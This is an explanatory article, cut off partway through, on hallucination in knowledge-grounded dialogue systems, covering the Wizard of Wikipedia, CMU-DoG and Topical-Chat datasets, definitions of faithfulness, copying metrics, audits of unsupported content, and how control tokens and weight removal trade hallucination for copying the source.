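# Hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue: copying the source and adding unsupported content

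## What a knowledge-grounded reply is and how it can go wrong

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a language model that receives a conversation and a text, and writes the next turn of the conversation from what the text contains. The text, or source, may be a sentence from Wikipedia, a film's plot summary or a few pages of a bank's website. Papers also call it the knowledge, the evidence or the grounding document. A reader can check the reply against the source. Without a source, a language model writes from memory, meaning whatever its weights retain from training, and a reader cannot easily trace where a claim came from.

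These systems go wrong in two opposite ways. Their replies may contain information that the source does not support, which researchers call hallucination, or they may recite the source and ignore the person. Both faults were already clear in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), in which people chatted with a model that drew on Wikipedia. Asked whether it liked Chicago deep dish pizza, the model replied that Chicago-style pizza comes in deep dish and stuffed forms. In another chat, it said that Granny Smith apples had a history of thousands of years in Asia and Europe. That is true of apples in general, but the Granny Smith variety first grew in Australia in the nineteenth century.

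### The task

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) define the task in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. At turn $n$, the system has the conversation history $H = (u_1, \dots, u_{n-1})$ and a source $K = (k_1, \dots, k_j)$. It must produce a reply $u_n$ that is coherent with $H$ and supported by some non-empty part of $K$. This task is less constrained than answering questions about a passage, because the previous turn is often a remark rather than a question, and many different replies to a remark would be acceptable.

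In one of the human conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia, a lifeguard explains that the job is to keep people from drowning. The other speaker can see a Wikipedia sentence about lifeguards in some areas who also carry out mountain rescues. That speaker replies that they have heard of places where lifeguards deal with emergencies away from the water, "like mountain rescues", and asks whether the lifeguard's own job includes them. The turns before this reply are $H$ and the Wikipedia sentence is $K$. The reply puts information from $K$ in new words and adds a question to continue the conversation. Soon afterwards, the lifeguard asks how the other speaker knows so much. The other speaker talks about spending time around beaches and not being a strong swimmer, which no sentence in Wikipedia supports. This is ordinary small talk between people, but it would be invention if it came from a machine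 that had learned to imitate such conversations.

Assistants that answer from retrieved documents do the same job today. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages that seem to match the user's question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes the reply. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, tested models on 666 such tasks, drawn from conversations that human annotators created using six document collections, including banking and telecoms. They prompted the models to answer in fewer than 150 words, grounded in the documents, and to say "I do not have specific information" if the documents held no answer. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition with much the same rules, where each system gets a dialogue history and reference passages and must keep strictly to the passages. Models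 still receive $H$ and $K$, but $K$ may now contain up to ten passages, and the prompt includes an instruction to stay within them, whereas older systems had to learn to do so from thousands of example conversations.

### The three datasets behind the early work

Those example conversations came mostly from three datasets, all of them written by paid crowdworkers chatting in pairs.

Wizard of Wikipedia has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics. One worker plays the "wizard", a knowledgeable speaker, and the other plays an "apprentice" who is curious about the topic. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search engine retrieves Wikipedia passages that the apprentice cannot see. The wizard clicks on the one sentence that the reply will be based on, or on "no sentence used", and then writes the reply. This selection gives each reply its own very short source, 27 words on average. Dinan and colleagues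 told wizards to use the text to write a relevant and engaging reply rather than simply parrot it. A trained model later plays the wizard.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) presents CMU-DoG, a dataset of 4,112 conversations about thirty films. The source is a section of text, averaging 215 words, made from the film's Wikipedia article. It contains either basic facts and reviews or one key scene, and a new section appears every few turns. In 2,128 of the conversations, only one of the two workers sees the text and tries to persuade the other to watch the film or skip it. In the other 1,984, both workers see the text and are told to discuss it and show whether they like the film.

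*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 11,000 conversations between pairs of workers, which Amazon first presented in 2019. Neither worker had a set role. Each got a reading set assembled from Washington Post articles, the openings of Wikipedia entries and "fun facts" from Reddit. The two sets were sometimes identical; when they differed, each worker knew something the other did not. With every message, the workers marked which section they had used, with "personal knowledge" as one of the options. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues put the average source length at 271 words, while *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 300.

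Non-experts can quickly check a reply against 27 words, but checking it against 300 takes much more work. For this reason, Dziri, Milton and colleagues had non-experts label 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, but had two linguists label only 200 replies from each of the other two datasets.

### What "faithful" means

The most exact definition comes from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*. FaithDial is a cleaned version of Wizard of Wikipedia, for which workers rewrote the replies that the source did not support. A reply $u_n$ is faithful to the source $K_n$ if and only if

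$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset, \text{ such that } \Gamma_n \models u_n .$$

The sign $\models$ stands for entailment, which means that if everything in $\Gamma_n$ is true, $u_n$ must be true too. The whole reply must therefore follow from one or more facts in the source.

The conversation history does no work in this condition. The definition introduces $H$ and then never uses it, so a reply can be perfectly faithful and have nothing to do with what the other person asked. The pizza reply above could pass. (A human judge does need $H$, if only to know what "yes" or "they" refers to, but that is a matter of reading the reply and not of whether the reply answers anyone.)

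Taken literally, the definition is also too strict for conversation. The FaithDial paper labels as faithful a model's reply that begins "I am a bot so I can't be a paramedic" and then paraphrases the source, even though a sentence about paramedics entails nothing about the speaker. The source doesn't entail admissions of ignorance either, yet the FaithDial guidelines require them when the source lacks the answer. In practice, annotators apply the test to a reply's claims about the topic and accept conversational remarks that the source doesn't support.

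Faithful does not mean true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give a neat case: a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is right about the world and unfaithful to the source. "Mars" would have been faithful and false. (Nor does faithful mean honest, since honesty depends on what a speaker takes to be true.)

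Papers differ on whether "hallucination" means a false statement or an unsupported one. Dziri, Milton and colleagues first describe it as producing factually invalid statements, but their labelling rules count any unsupported statement, true or not. Their results are based on those rules, and most work on grounded dialogue follows the same convention. Some later surveys of large language models also count factual errors as hallucination. Bang and colleagues argue against this, reasoning that hallucination can be judged using only the material the model had, whereas judging truth requires an authority outside the system.

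### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) divides unsupported content into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its dialogue example, the source lists tennis's "Big Four" as Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray. A reply that claims to like "Roger Nadal" is intrinsic because it combines two players' names. A reply that prefers Djokovic and adds a claim about his place in the top ten is extrinsic because the source gives no rankings.

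Extrinsic content can be correct and is sometimes welcome. Ji and colleagues point out that it may add useful background, and that people tolerate more of it in dialogue than in summaries because a conversation should also be engaging. But a reader can't tell from the source whether a given addition is correct.

The two are hard to separate. In a pilot study for *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, annotators tried to distinguish contradictions, unverifiable additions and off-topic replies. The boundaries were so hard to define and annotate that the final scheme puts all three in a single class, "not attributable". The terms have also changed meaning. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for any conflict with the input, including content the input merely fails to support, and "extrinsic" for conflict with the model's training data. By their definitions, the claim about Djokovic's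 ranking becomes intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the change to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there may be no source text to contradict. The older definitions still fit grounded dialogue because it always has a source text.

### Five kinds of reply

Dziri, Milton and colleagues sort replies with a short series of questions. They first ask whether the reply contains information that the source does not support. If it does, they ask whether it also contains information that the source does support, which separates partly unsupported replies from wholly unsupported ones. If the reply has no unsupported information, they ask whether it conveys anything specific or is generic. If it is specific, they ask whether it cooperates with what the other person said. Two linguists who worked through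 200 Wizard of Wikipedia replies agreed closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Crowdworkers reached 0.75.

Suppose the source is this invented sentence, which has 27 words, the Wizard of Wikipedia average: "Most waves fit for surfing break in the ocean, but some form in lakes, and a few rivers also have a standing wave or a tidal bore." The user asks, "Are there waves for surfing anywhere besides the ocean?"

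| Type | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes. You can find them on some lakes, and a handful of rivers have them too. |
| Partly unsupported | Yes, a few rivers have them, and surfers in Munich have ridden one for decades. |
| Wholly unsupported | I surf every weekend, and nothing beats a winter morning in Cornwall. |
| Generic | Good question, I'm not sure about that. |
| Uncooperative | Most waves fit for surfing break in the ocean. |

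The claim about Munich is true, but the reply is still partly unsupported because the source doesn't contain that claim. People write replies like the Cornwall one when they chat, and the human speakers in all three datasets do so often.

A generic reply is a fault when the source contains the answer, as it did here. If the source had covered only the history of surfboards, "I'm not sure" would have been the right reply, and the prompt used by Rosenthal and colleagues requires a very similar one. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues put generic replies in a separate class because a scoring method should not rate an admission of ignorance as badly as a misleading claim.

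The term "uncooperative" goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers expect one another to be relevant, informative and truthful. The surfing reply is misleading as well as unhelpful, because a user who asked about places other than the ocean would probably conclude from it that there are none, even though every word comes from the source. In a milder case, an apprentice wrote about failing to find a job, mentioned going back to school to become a counsellor, and asked what the human wizard did for a living. The wizard answered that marketing is used to create customers and keep them happy.

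### Measuring how much a reply copies

Both of those uncooperative replies stay close to the source's own wording, which raises the question of how to put a number on copying. The usual measures come from research on news summaries. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, go through a summary from left to right. At each word they look for the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the article, mark that run as a copied fragment, and continue after it. If the word does not occur in the article, they move on by one. For dialogue, put the reply $u$ in place of the summary and the source $K$ in place of the article. With $F$ the set of copied fragments, $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment and $|u|$ the number of words in the reply,

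$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2 .$$

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the average, over all the reply's words, of the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. This equals the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the number of words in the reply, so one long fragment counts for far more than several short ones.

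Two ten-word answers to the surfing question show the difference between coverage and density. "Yes, because a few rivers also have a standing wave" has two new words followed by a run of eight from the source. Its coverage is 8/10 = 0.8 and its density is 8²/10 = 6.4. "Yes, some form inland, in lakes or a few rivers" also has eight words from the source, but in four runs of two: "some form", "in lakes", "or a" and "few rivers". Its coverage is also 0.8, but its density is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/10 = 1.6.

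The same contrast appears in real data. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues compared FaithDial, whose editors were not allowed to copy segments of the source, with the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies. Coverage was similar, but density was always low in FaithDial and often high in the original. A paraphrase about rivers still needs the word "rivers", so coverage stays high even when editors don't copy whole segments.

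Density has no fixed upper limit. When a reply is a single copied run, its density equals its length, so the uncooperative reply in the table has coverage 1.0 and density 9, and a reply that copied the whole source would have density 27. The faithful paraphrase has coverage of about 0.38 and density of about 0.75.

Neither coverage nor density depends on meaning. "Most rivers have waves fit for surfing" has a coverage of 1.0, because all its words come from the source, and a density of about 2.7, but it contradicts the source.

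## How human conversations teach models to add unsupported content

High coverage and density are signs that a reply copies its source, but the fine-tuned dialogue models of 2021 to 2023 mostly erred by adding unsupported content. They did so partly because most replies in the human conversations they learned from contained something the source did not support.

### The audit of the three datasets

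Dziri, Milton and colleagues showed this in 2022 by checking the training data, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their two linguists, both students, had practised by writing out the reasons for 50 of their ratings. They sorted 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset into the five types described above. They agreed with each other almost as closely on CMU-DoG (0.85) and Topical-Chat (0.83) as on Wizard of Wikipedia. Four crowdworkers, who had passed a 14-question test and a trial round, rated the 4,000 further replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

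| Human replies, as the linguists labelled them | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Any unsupported content | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |

The totals are similar, but a typical Wizard of Wikipedia reply takes a fact from the source and adds something to it, while a typical CMU-DoG reply takes nothing from the source. The Wizard of Wikipedia total is more surprising because the audit left out every turn in which the wizard had chosen no sentence, so all 200 replies came from workers who had just clicked on the sentence they meant to use.

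The CMU-DoG total may slightly overcount unsupported replies. New sections of text appeared beneath the old ones, so a worker could still name an actor from the cast list while discussing a later scene. If the linguists compared each reply only with the current section, they would have marked that name as unsupported.

The crowdworkers found unsupported content in 74.4% of their larger sample from Wizard of Wikipedia. The linguists' figure of 62% came from 200 replies, which makes it uncertain by about seven points either way. That is not enough to explain the gap, so the crowdworkers probably applied the labels more strictly than the linguists. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues later found 71.4% when they labelled the dataset on a larger scale for FaithDial, so the linguists' 62% looks like the low end of the range.

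### Mostly opinions and stories

The annotators also labelled what each reply was doing, using William Stiles's 1992 scheme of speech acts. "Disclosure" reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences. "Edification" gives objective information, whether right or wrong. The other labels cover advice, questions, agreement or disagreement, and bare acknowledgements such as "Mmm". A reply can have several labels. Inter-annotator agreement was somewhat lower for these labels, at 0.72 to 0.78 for the linguists and 0.61 for the crowdworkers.

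Disclosure accounted for most of the unsupported content, at 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Added facts were the other common kind. One wizard's reply contained both. The source said that waves fit for surfing occur mainly in the ocean. The wizard told the apprentice about a hidden cove nearby with great waves, which is disclosure, then said that such waves are found mainly in the *Pacific* ocean, which is an added fact and incorrect.

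How bad a figure of 62% is depends on whether personal disclosure counts as hallucination. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, put opinions, suggestions and personal remarks in a separate "non-verifiable" class and do not check them against the source. Under that convention, perhaps half of the 62% would not count. But these replies were used to train models, and a personal remark such as the one about a cove near home would be false coming from a model.

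### What the workers were asked to do

Dziri, Milton and colleagues blame weak incentives to stay with the source. The instructions to the workers support this explanation. Besides asking for engaging replies, Dinan and colleagues told each wizard "You have just met the other person, who seems quite curious". They drew the topics from an earlier collection of invented personalities, with lines such as "I recently got a cat", so the conversations began from hobbies and tastes. People chatting about such topics are likely to mention their own lives, which the source doesn't cover.

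Zhou and colleagues gave CMU-DoG workers instructions that were hard to reconcile. Workers were told not to use personal knowledge that was missing from the document, but the pairs who had to show whether they liked the film were also told to imagine that they had just watched it. A plot summary cannot establish that a reader liked the film. Zhou and colleagues classed 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations as low quality because they shared so little wording with their documents, but still trained their own models on all the conversations.

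For Topical-Chat, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues required at least 20 turns per conversation. After each message, the worker who wrote it picked an emotion for it from a list that included angry, happy and fearful, and the partner rated it from poor to excellent. Workers earned a bonus for exceptionally good conversations. A partner with a different reading set can judge whether a message is pleasant to receive, but often cannot judge whether it follows from the source.

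Paid workers can stay with a source. The workers who edited replies for FaithDial came from the same online marketplace, but they had different instructions and daily checks, and they left unsupported content in only 5.6% of the replies.

### Models that go further than their data

A model that imitated Wizard of Wikipedia perfectly would produce unsupported content in about 62% of its replies. A higher share is amplification, which Dziri, Milton and colleagues looked for in models trained on each dataset. One was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which received the source and the conversation as one continuous text. Another was DoHA, which builds on the pre-trained model BART and attends to the source and the conversation separately. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies per model and dataset. The table gives the share with any unsupported content, with the wholly unsupported share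 in brackets.

| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% (19.7%) | 81.2% (66.0%) | 68.5% (39.6%) |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% (61.4%) | 81.5% (75.5%) | 72.5% (62.5%) |
| Topical-Chat | 63.9% (46.8%) | 79.0% (70.5%) | 78.0% (53.0%) |

According to the paper's table, GPT-2 raised the overall hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia by 19.2 points, although the paper's prose describes this as a rise in "full" hallucination. The share of wholly unsupported replies rose by far more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while the partly unsupported share fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. Human wizards usually combined a fact with some chat, but GPT-2 mostly produced the chat without the fact.

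Both models amplified disclosure in particular. Given a definition of cinematography and asked for its opinion, GPT-2 produced "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now." DoHA's reply stayed closer to the text, claiming to enjoy "the science and art of motion-picture photography". In a conversation about the film *Mean Girls*, DoHA's reply agreed that an actress was great and added that she was better than Mark Waters, the film's director.

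The evidence for amplification is strong for GPT-2 and weaker for DoHA. With 200 replies in each group, DoHA's rises of 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia and 6 points on CMU-DoG could be chance, but its 14-point rise on Topical-Chat and all three of GPT-2's rises are too large to be chance. The human and model replies also came from different conversations, the human ones from the training set and the models' from the test set. If the true human share in Wizard of Wikipedia is closer to the crowdworkers' 74.4%, GPT-2's excess shrinks to about seven points and DoHA's disappears, although that comparison would mix the judgements of different annotators.

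Not every model amplifies the unsupported content in its training data. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, and their judges found unsupported content in 48.0% of its replies, well below either estimate for the human data. For a third model in the 2022 audit, which used control tokens to steer replies towards the source, the figure was 36.0% on the same dataset, though this method has a drawback that the next section describes. So models learn from the data to add unsupported content, but how much they add depends a good deal on their design.

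### Four proposed causes

Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might do worse than its training data. They left testing all four to later work, which has examined some much more closely than others.

**Maximum-likelihood training on noisy targets.** Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the human reply as probable as possible. For a reply with words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, it minimises the loss

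$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, H, K).$$

$L$ does not depend on whether $K$ supports the word $w_t$. When the target reply mentions a hidden cove, training raises the probability of "cove" just as it would for a word from the source. The logarithm worsens the problem because it heavily penalizes low probabilities. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, one at 0.01 adds 4.6, and one at zero would add infinitely much. The model therefore has to keep some probability for every odd reply in the training data, even if the reply is just noise.

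This explanation is the best tested of the four. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained T5 in several ways and had people judge its replies to the same test conversations. T5 trained on the unedited Wizard of Wikipedia produced unsupported content in 55.8% of replies. That fell to 42.5% with loss truncation, a method that drops the training examples with the highest loss, and to 23.2% with training on FaithDial's edited replies. Noisy targets are evidently a large part of the problem but not all of it, because 23.2% is still about four times the 5.6% in the edited data.

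During training, the model predicts each word from the words a person wrote before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it writes a reply, it predicts from its own earlier words instead, including any mistakes, which training did not prepare it to handle. This mismatch is called **exposure bias**. For example, once GPT-2 has written "I've been doing", the most likely continuations are about a career, and the source has little influence on what comes next.

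The mechanism is plausible, but in the audit it remains a conjecture for these dialogue models. The closest evidence concerns errors that carry over from one turn to the next. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people classify the errors of a GPT-2 model that drew on a database of facts. About 4% of its replies contained an error that followed from an invented name already in the conversation. This shows a model building on earlier errors, but not how much teacher forcing contributes.

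**Random sampling at decoding.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a decoding method then selects one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$. The audit used nucleus sampling with $p = 0.6$. Dziri, Milton and colleagues conjecture that the models often gave the correct reply the highest probability, but that random sampling produced a different reply.

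Less random decoding can reduce the unsupported content found in the data or increase it, depending on whether the faithful reply comes out as the likeliest. In an invented example, four people in ten similar training conversations give the source's fact in identical words beginning with "Yes", and the other six begin with "I" and tell six different stories. A well-fitted model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first word. Greedy decoding then starts every reply with "I", and so does nucleus sampling at $p = 0.6$, because "I" alone reaches the threshold. Unsupported content rises from 60% of the data to 100% of the output. Beam search could instead choose the faithful reply, which has a probability of 0.4 as a whole, while each story has only 0.1.

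The early tests were correspondingly mixed. Santhanam and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes on Wizard of Wikipedia and compared beam search with nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$. When the models received the sentence that the human wizard had chosen, nucleus sampling gave *less* hallucination in three of the four sizes. In the largest, the rates were 3.2% for nucleus sampling and 8.0% for beam search. With automatically retrieved passages, beam search did better in the two smaller sizes and worse in the two larger ones. Each figure rests on about 52 replies, though, and the annotators' agreement on hallucination was only 0.21. (The rates are so much lower than the audit's 81.2% largely because Santhanam and colleagues had already removed the opinions and small talk.)

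Das and colleagues found a clearer difference with 200 replies per method. Human judges marked 21.1% of replies as hallucinated under greedy decoding and 20.6% under beam search, compared with 31.6% for nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$ and 36.9% at $p = 0.5$. The advantage of greedy decoding over both nucleus settings is probably real. The difference between the two nucleus settings is within sampling error and may be due to chance, but if randomness alone caused hallucination, the narrower setting of 0.5 should have done better than 0.9.

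In the broadest comparison, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters under five decoding methods. On the FaithDial conversations, greedy decoding and beam search scored better than random sampling on most automatic measures, including the verdicts of a GPT-4 model, which matched human labels best on average. Two measures based on similarity of meaning were exceptions. Automatic scores are weaker evidence than human judgments, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that most of these scores agree poorly with people. Still, their result agrees with that of Das and colleagues, and on balance random sampling does seem to add some unsupported content.

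**Habits from pre-training.** Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 had learned to predict text from the internet, where people often talk about themselves. Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggest that biases from pre-training shape how the models behave. This is the vaguest of the four proposals. It could explain why T5 still produced unsupported content after training on FaithDial's edited replies, but exposure bias, decoding or a failure to process the source correctly would explain it equally well. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies only the pre-training text, and the audit doesn't include one.

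### Assistants that never learned from these conversations

An assistant that works from a prompt and retrieved documents does not need to be trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Rosenthal and colleagues, for example, used a prompt to instruct the model to stay within the documents, which is nearly the opposite of what the wizards were asked to do. This approach removes the most direct cause of unsupported content in the older systems, which learned to imitate friendly conversation between strangers. Kulkarni and colleagues offer some support for this. They did no fine-tuning on dialogue data, and compared pre-trained models with versions that had received instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. The instruction-tuned versions hallucinated less on the FaithDial conversations, according to both the GPT-4 judge and a classifier built for dialogue.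 The lesson about targets presumably still holds, because the loss function distinguishes supported words from unsupported ones no better than it did in 2022. An assistant fine-tuned on answers that go beyond their documents can be expected to learn to do the same.

The choice of decoding method matters less than it did, at least at ordinary settings. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 models with downloadable weights at different temperatures. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of possible next words more even. They did not study dialogue, but some of their tasks required models to find an answer in a given text. In one, they hid 16 pieces of information in novels and asked for each. At the default temperature of 1, the choice of sampling method made little difference. At 1.5, in texts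 of a million tokens (words or parts of words), models recovered 59% of the items with top-p sampling and 73% to 78% with methods that admit fewer unlikely words.

The number of candidate tokens explains much of this. At temperature 1, top-p with $p = 0.9$ typically left only two tokens to choose from, so a random draw could do little harm. At temperature 2, it left about 90,000. Roush and colleagues think that small sampling errors accumulate, each moving the text further from anything the model can continue well. This resembles the idea behind exposure bias, and it is likewise their interpretation, which they did not measure.

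Replacing a source chosen by a person with one retrieved by a search component can also cause hallucination, and this cause does apply to retrieval-based assistants. The 2022 audit could not have found it, because the human replies it examined came with a source that the worker had selected or been given. Santhanam and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 models with the passage that a search component ranked first among 21 million from Wikipedia. Hallucination rose in all twelve combinations of model size and decoding method, from an average of 13% with the sentence the wizard had chosen to 30% with the retrieved passage.

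## How training against unsupported content leads to copying

Once it was clear that early models had learned from human replies to add unsupported content, researchers tried to prevent this by labelling the replies in the training data, editing the model's weights, or having people rewrite the replies. All three approaches made models more faithful. Labelling and weight editing also made them copy more and respond less to the other speaker, because repeating the source is the easiest way to meet a target that only requires replies to be supported.

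### Control tokens

The control-token model in the 2022 audit used a method from *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted a system that shares only information from the source, with no opinions or invented hobbies, but they also wanted natural replies and wrote that pure extraction would not be enough. Few of the 73,571 training replies in Wizard of Wikipedia fitted this description. About 44% were in the first person, and an NLI model judged that only 23% followed from the source. Rashkin and colleagues kept all the replies and labelled each one so that the model could learn to distinguish the different kinds of reply.

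A program gives each training reply three labels. The voice label records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun. The overlap label records whether the reply falls in the high, medium or low third for lexical precision, the share of its words that also occur in the source. Lexical precision is nearly the same as coverage. The entailment label records whether an NLI model predicts that the source entails the reply.

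The program then puts these labels, as special tokens, in front of the source and the conversation. The training loss is essentially unchanged, but the model now uses the labels as well to predict each word. Training on a reply about a hidden cove still raises the probability of "cove", but mainly when the labels indicate a first-person reply that the source does not entail. When the system writes a new reply, it always supplies the labels for no first person, high overlap and entailment, so the model produces the kind of reply that had those labels in training.

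Rashkin and colleagues tested the labels separately and together on T5, using conversations about topics that also appeared in training.

| Labels used with T5 | Replies without first person | Lexical precision | Predicted entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| Voice | 99.4% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Overlap | 63.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Entailment | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 99.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% |

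The controlled models were bound to score better on these measures, which were also their training targets. Rashkin and colleagues therefore gave more weight to human judgement. Three people rated each of 100 replies per model from 1 to 5. The labels raised T5's average for faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and for objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53. Fluency stayed at 5.00. Relevance to the conversation fell by a small but statistically significant amount, from 4.84 to 4.66.

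### A copied sentence meets all three targets

Suppose a system answers every question about surfing by repeating the invented 27-word source from earlier. This copy meets all three targets whatever the user asked. Its lexical precision is 100% because all its words come from the source, the source entails it because a sentence entails itself, and, like most encyclopedia text, it doesn't use the word "I". The faithful paraphrase about lakes and "a handful of rivers" has a lexical precision of only 38%, which is below the training average of 43%, so it probably would not have earned the "high" label.

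None of the labels takes the conversation into account. Lexical precision correlated strongly with human ratings of faithfulness (0.83) but hardly at all with ratings of relevance (0.05). Predicted entailment had correlations of 0.68 with faithfulness and 0.01 with relevance.

One of the paper's examples shows both failures. A user remarks that riding a bike is hard without a sense of balance, and the source is a sentence about unicycles. Plain GPT-2 gave a sympathetic reply that included the question "what about you?" and used nothing from the source. GPT-2 with control tokens produced "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials", which is the source without its opening phrase. That reply has a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 13. In another example, a user asks when a chemist made Chanel's first perfume. Plain T5 answered "he was making it in the 1920s",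 while T5 with control tokens recited a long sentence about the spirit of that decade.

The entailment label alone raised lexical precision to 77.7%, slightly more than the overlap label did, even though the overlap label is closer to an instruction to copy. In Wizard of Wikipedia, replies that an NLI model classifies as entailed tend to reuse the source's words, so a model that learns to produce entailed replies also learns to reuse those words. Selecting training replies by the same measures, without control tokens, is apparently also enough to bring a model's wording closer to the source. Rashkin and colleagues trained another T5, without any labels, on just the 12,000 or so replies that already met all three targets. On the test set it reached 85.6% for lexical precision and 91.9% for predicted entailment, against 84.3% and 89.0% with control tokens.

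### What the audit found

The ratings from Rashkin and colleagues suggest a minor drawback. The linguists in the 2022 audit found a much larger one when they sorted replies from a GPT-2 model with control tokens into the five types.

| Dataset and speaker | Any unsupported content | Faithful | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia: humans | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
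| Wizard of Wikipedia: GPT-2 with control tokens | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |
| CMU-DoG: GPT-2 | 81.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| CMU-DoG: GPT-2 with control tokens | 67.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| Topical-Chat: GPT-2 | 79.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Topical-Chat: GPT-2 with control tokens | 65.2% | 12.1% | 20.7% |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens cut the share of unsupported replies by 45 points compared with plain GPT-2. But the share of uncooperative replies rose by 38 points, while the share that were both supported and responsive rose by only 8 and stayed below the human level. Dziri, Milton and colleagues found that most of the uncooperative replies copied large pieces of the source, or all of it, without adapting the text to the conversation.

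On the other two datasets, control tokens only brought unsupported content back down to about the human level. The sources there are eight to eleven times as long, and fewer human replies use only information from them, so the model had fewer good examples to learn from. With the first person discouraged, its remaining errors changed from invented experiences to mostly invented facts.

Differences in the models and the questions help explain why the raters saw a slight loss of relevance and the linguists a 42% failure rate. The raters judged T5, while the linguists judged GPT-2. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether a reply was natural after the previous turn, and a stray fact about unicycles can pass as natural in a chat about unicycles. The linguists asked whether the reply cooperated with the other speaker, which is a harder test for a recited sentence to pass.

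The trade-off looks even worse in a third human evaluation. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) compared T5 with and without control tokens, this time using beam search instead of random sampling. Raters found 90.7% of the controlled replies attributable to the source, against 88.0% for plain T5, a difference well within the margin of error. With control tokens, fit with the conversation fell from 0.761 to 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1. Control tokens seem to add little faithfulness when less random decoding already keeps a model close to its source.

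### Subtracting what a model learned from bad replies

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tried changing the model's weights directly. They built on task arithmetic, which treats the difference between a model's weights before and after some training as what the model learned from it. Adding this difference to a model's weights strengthens the learned behaviour, and subtracting it weakens that behaviour.

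Elastic Weight Removal starts from a model with weights $\theta_0$, fine-tuned on all the dialogue data. Daheim and colleagues used Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5. They then trained a copy of this model on only hallucinated replies to get an "anti-expert" with weights $\theta_{AE}$. For Wizard of Wikipedia, they identified hallucinated replies using FaithDial's labels. For datasets without such labels, they paired human replies with randomly chosen sources, which leaves most replies unsupported. The change to subtract is $\tau = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$.

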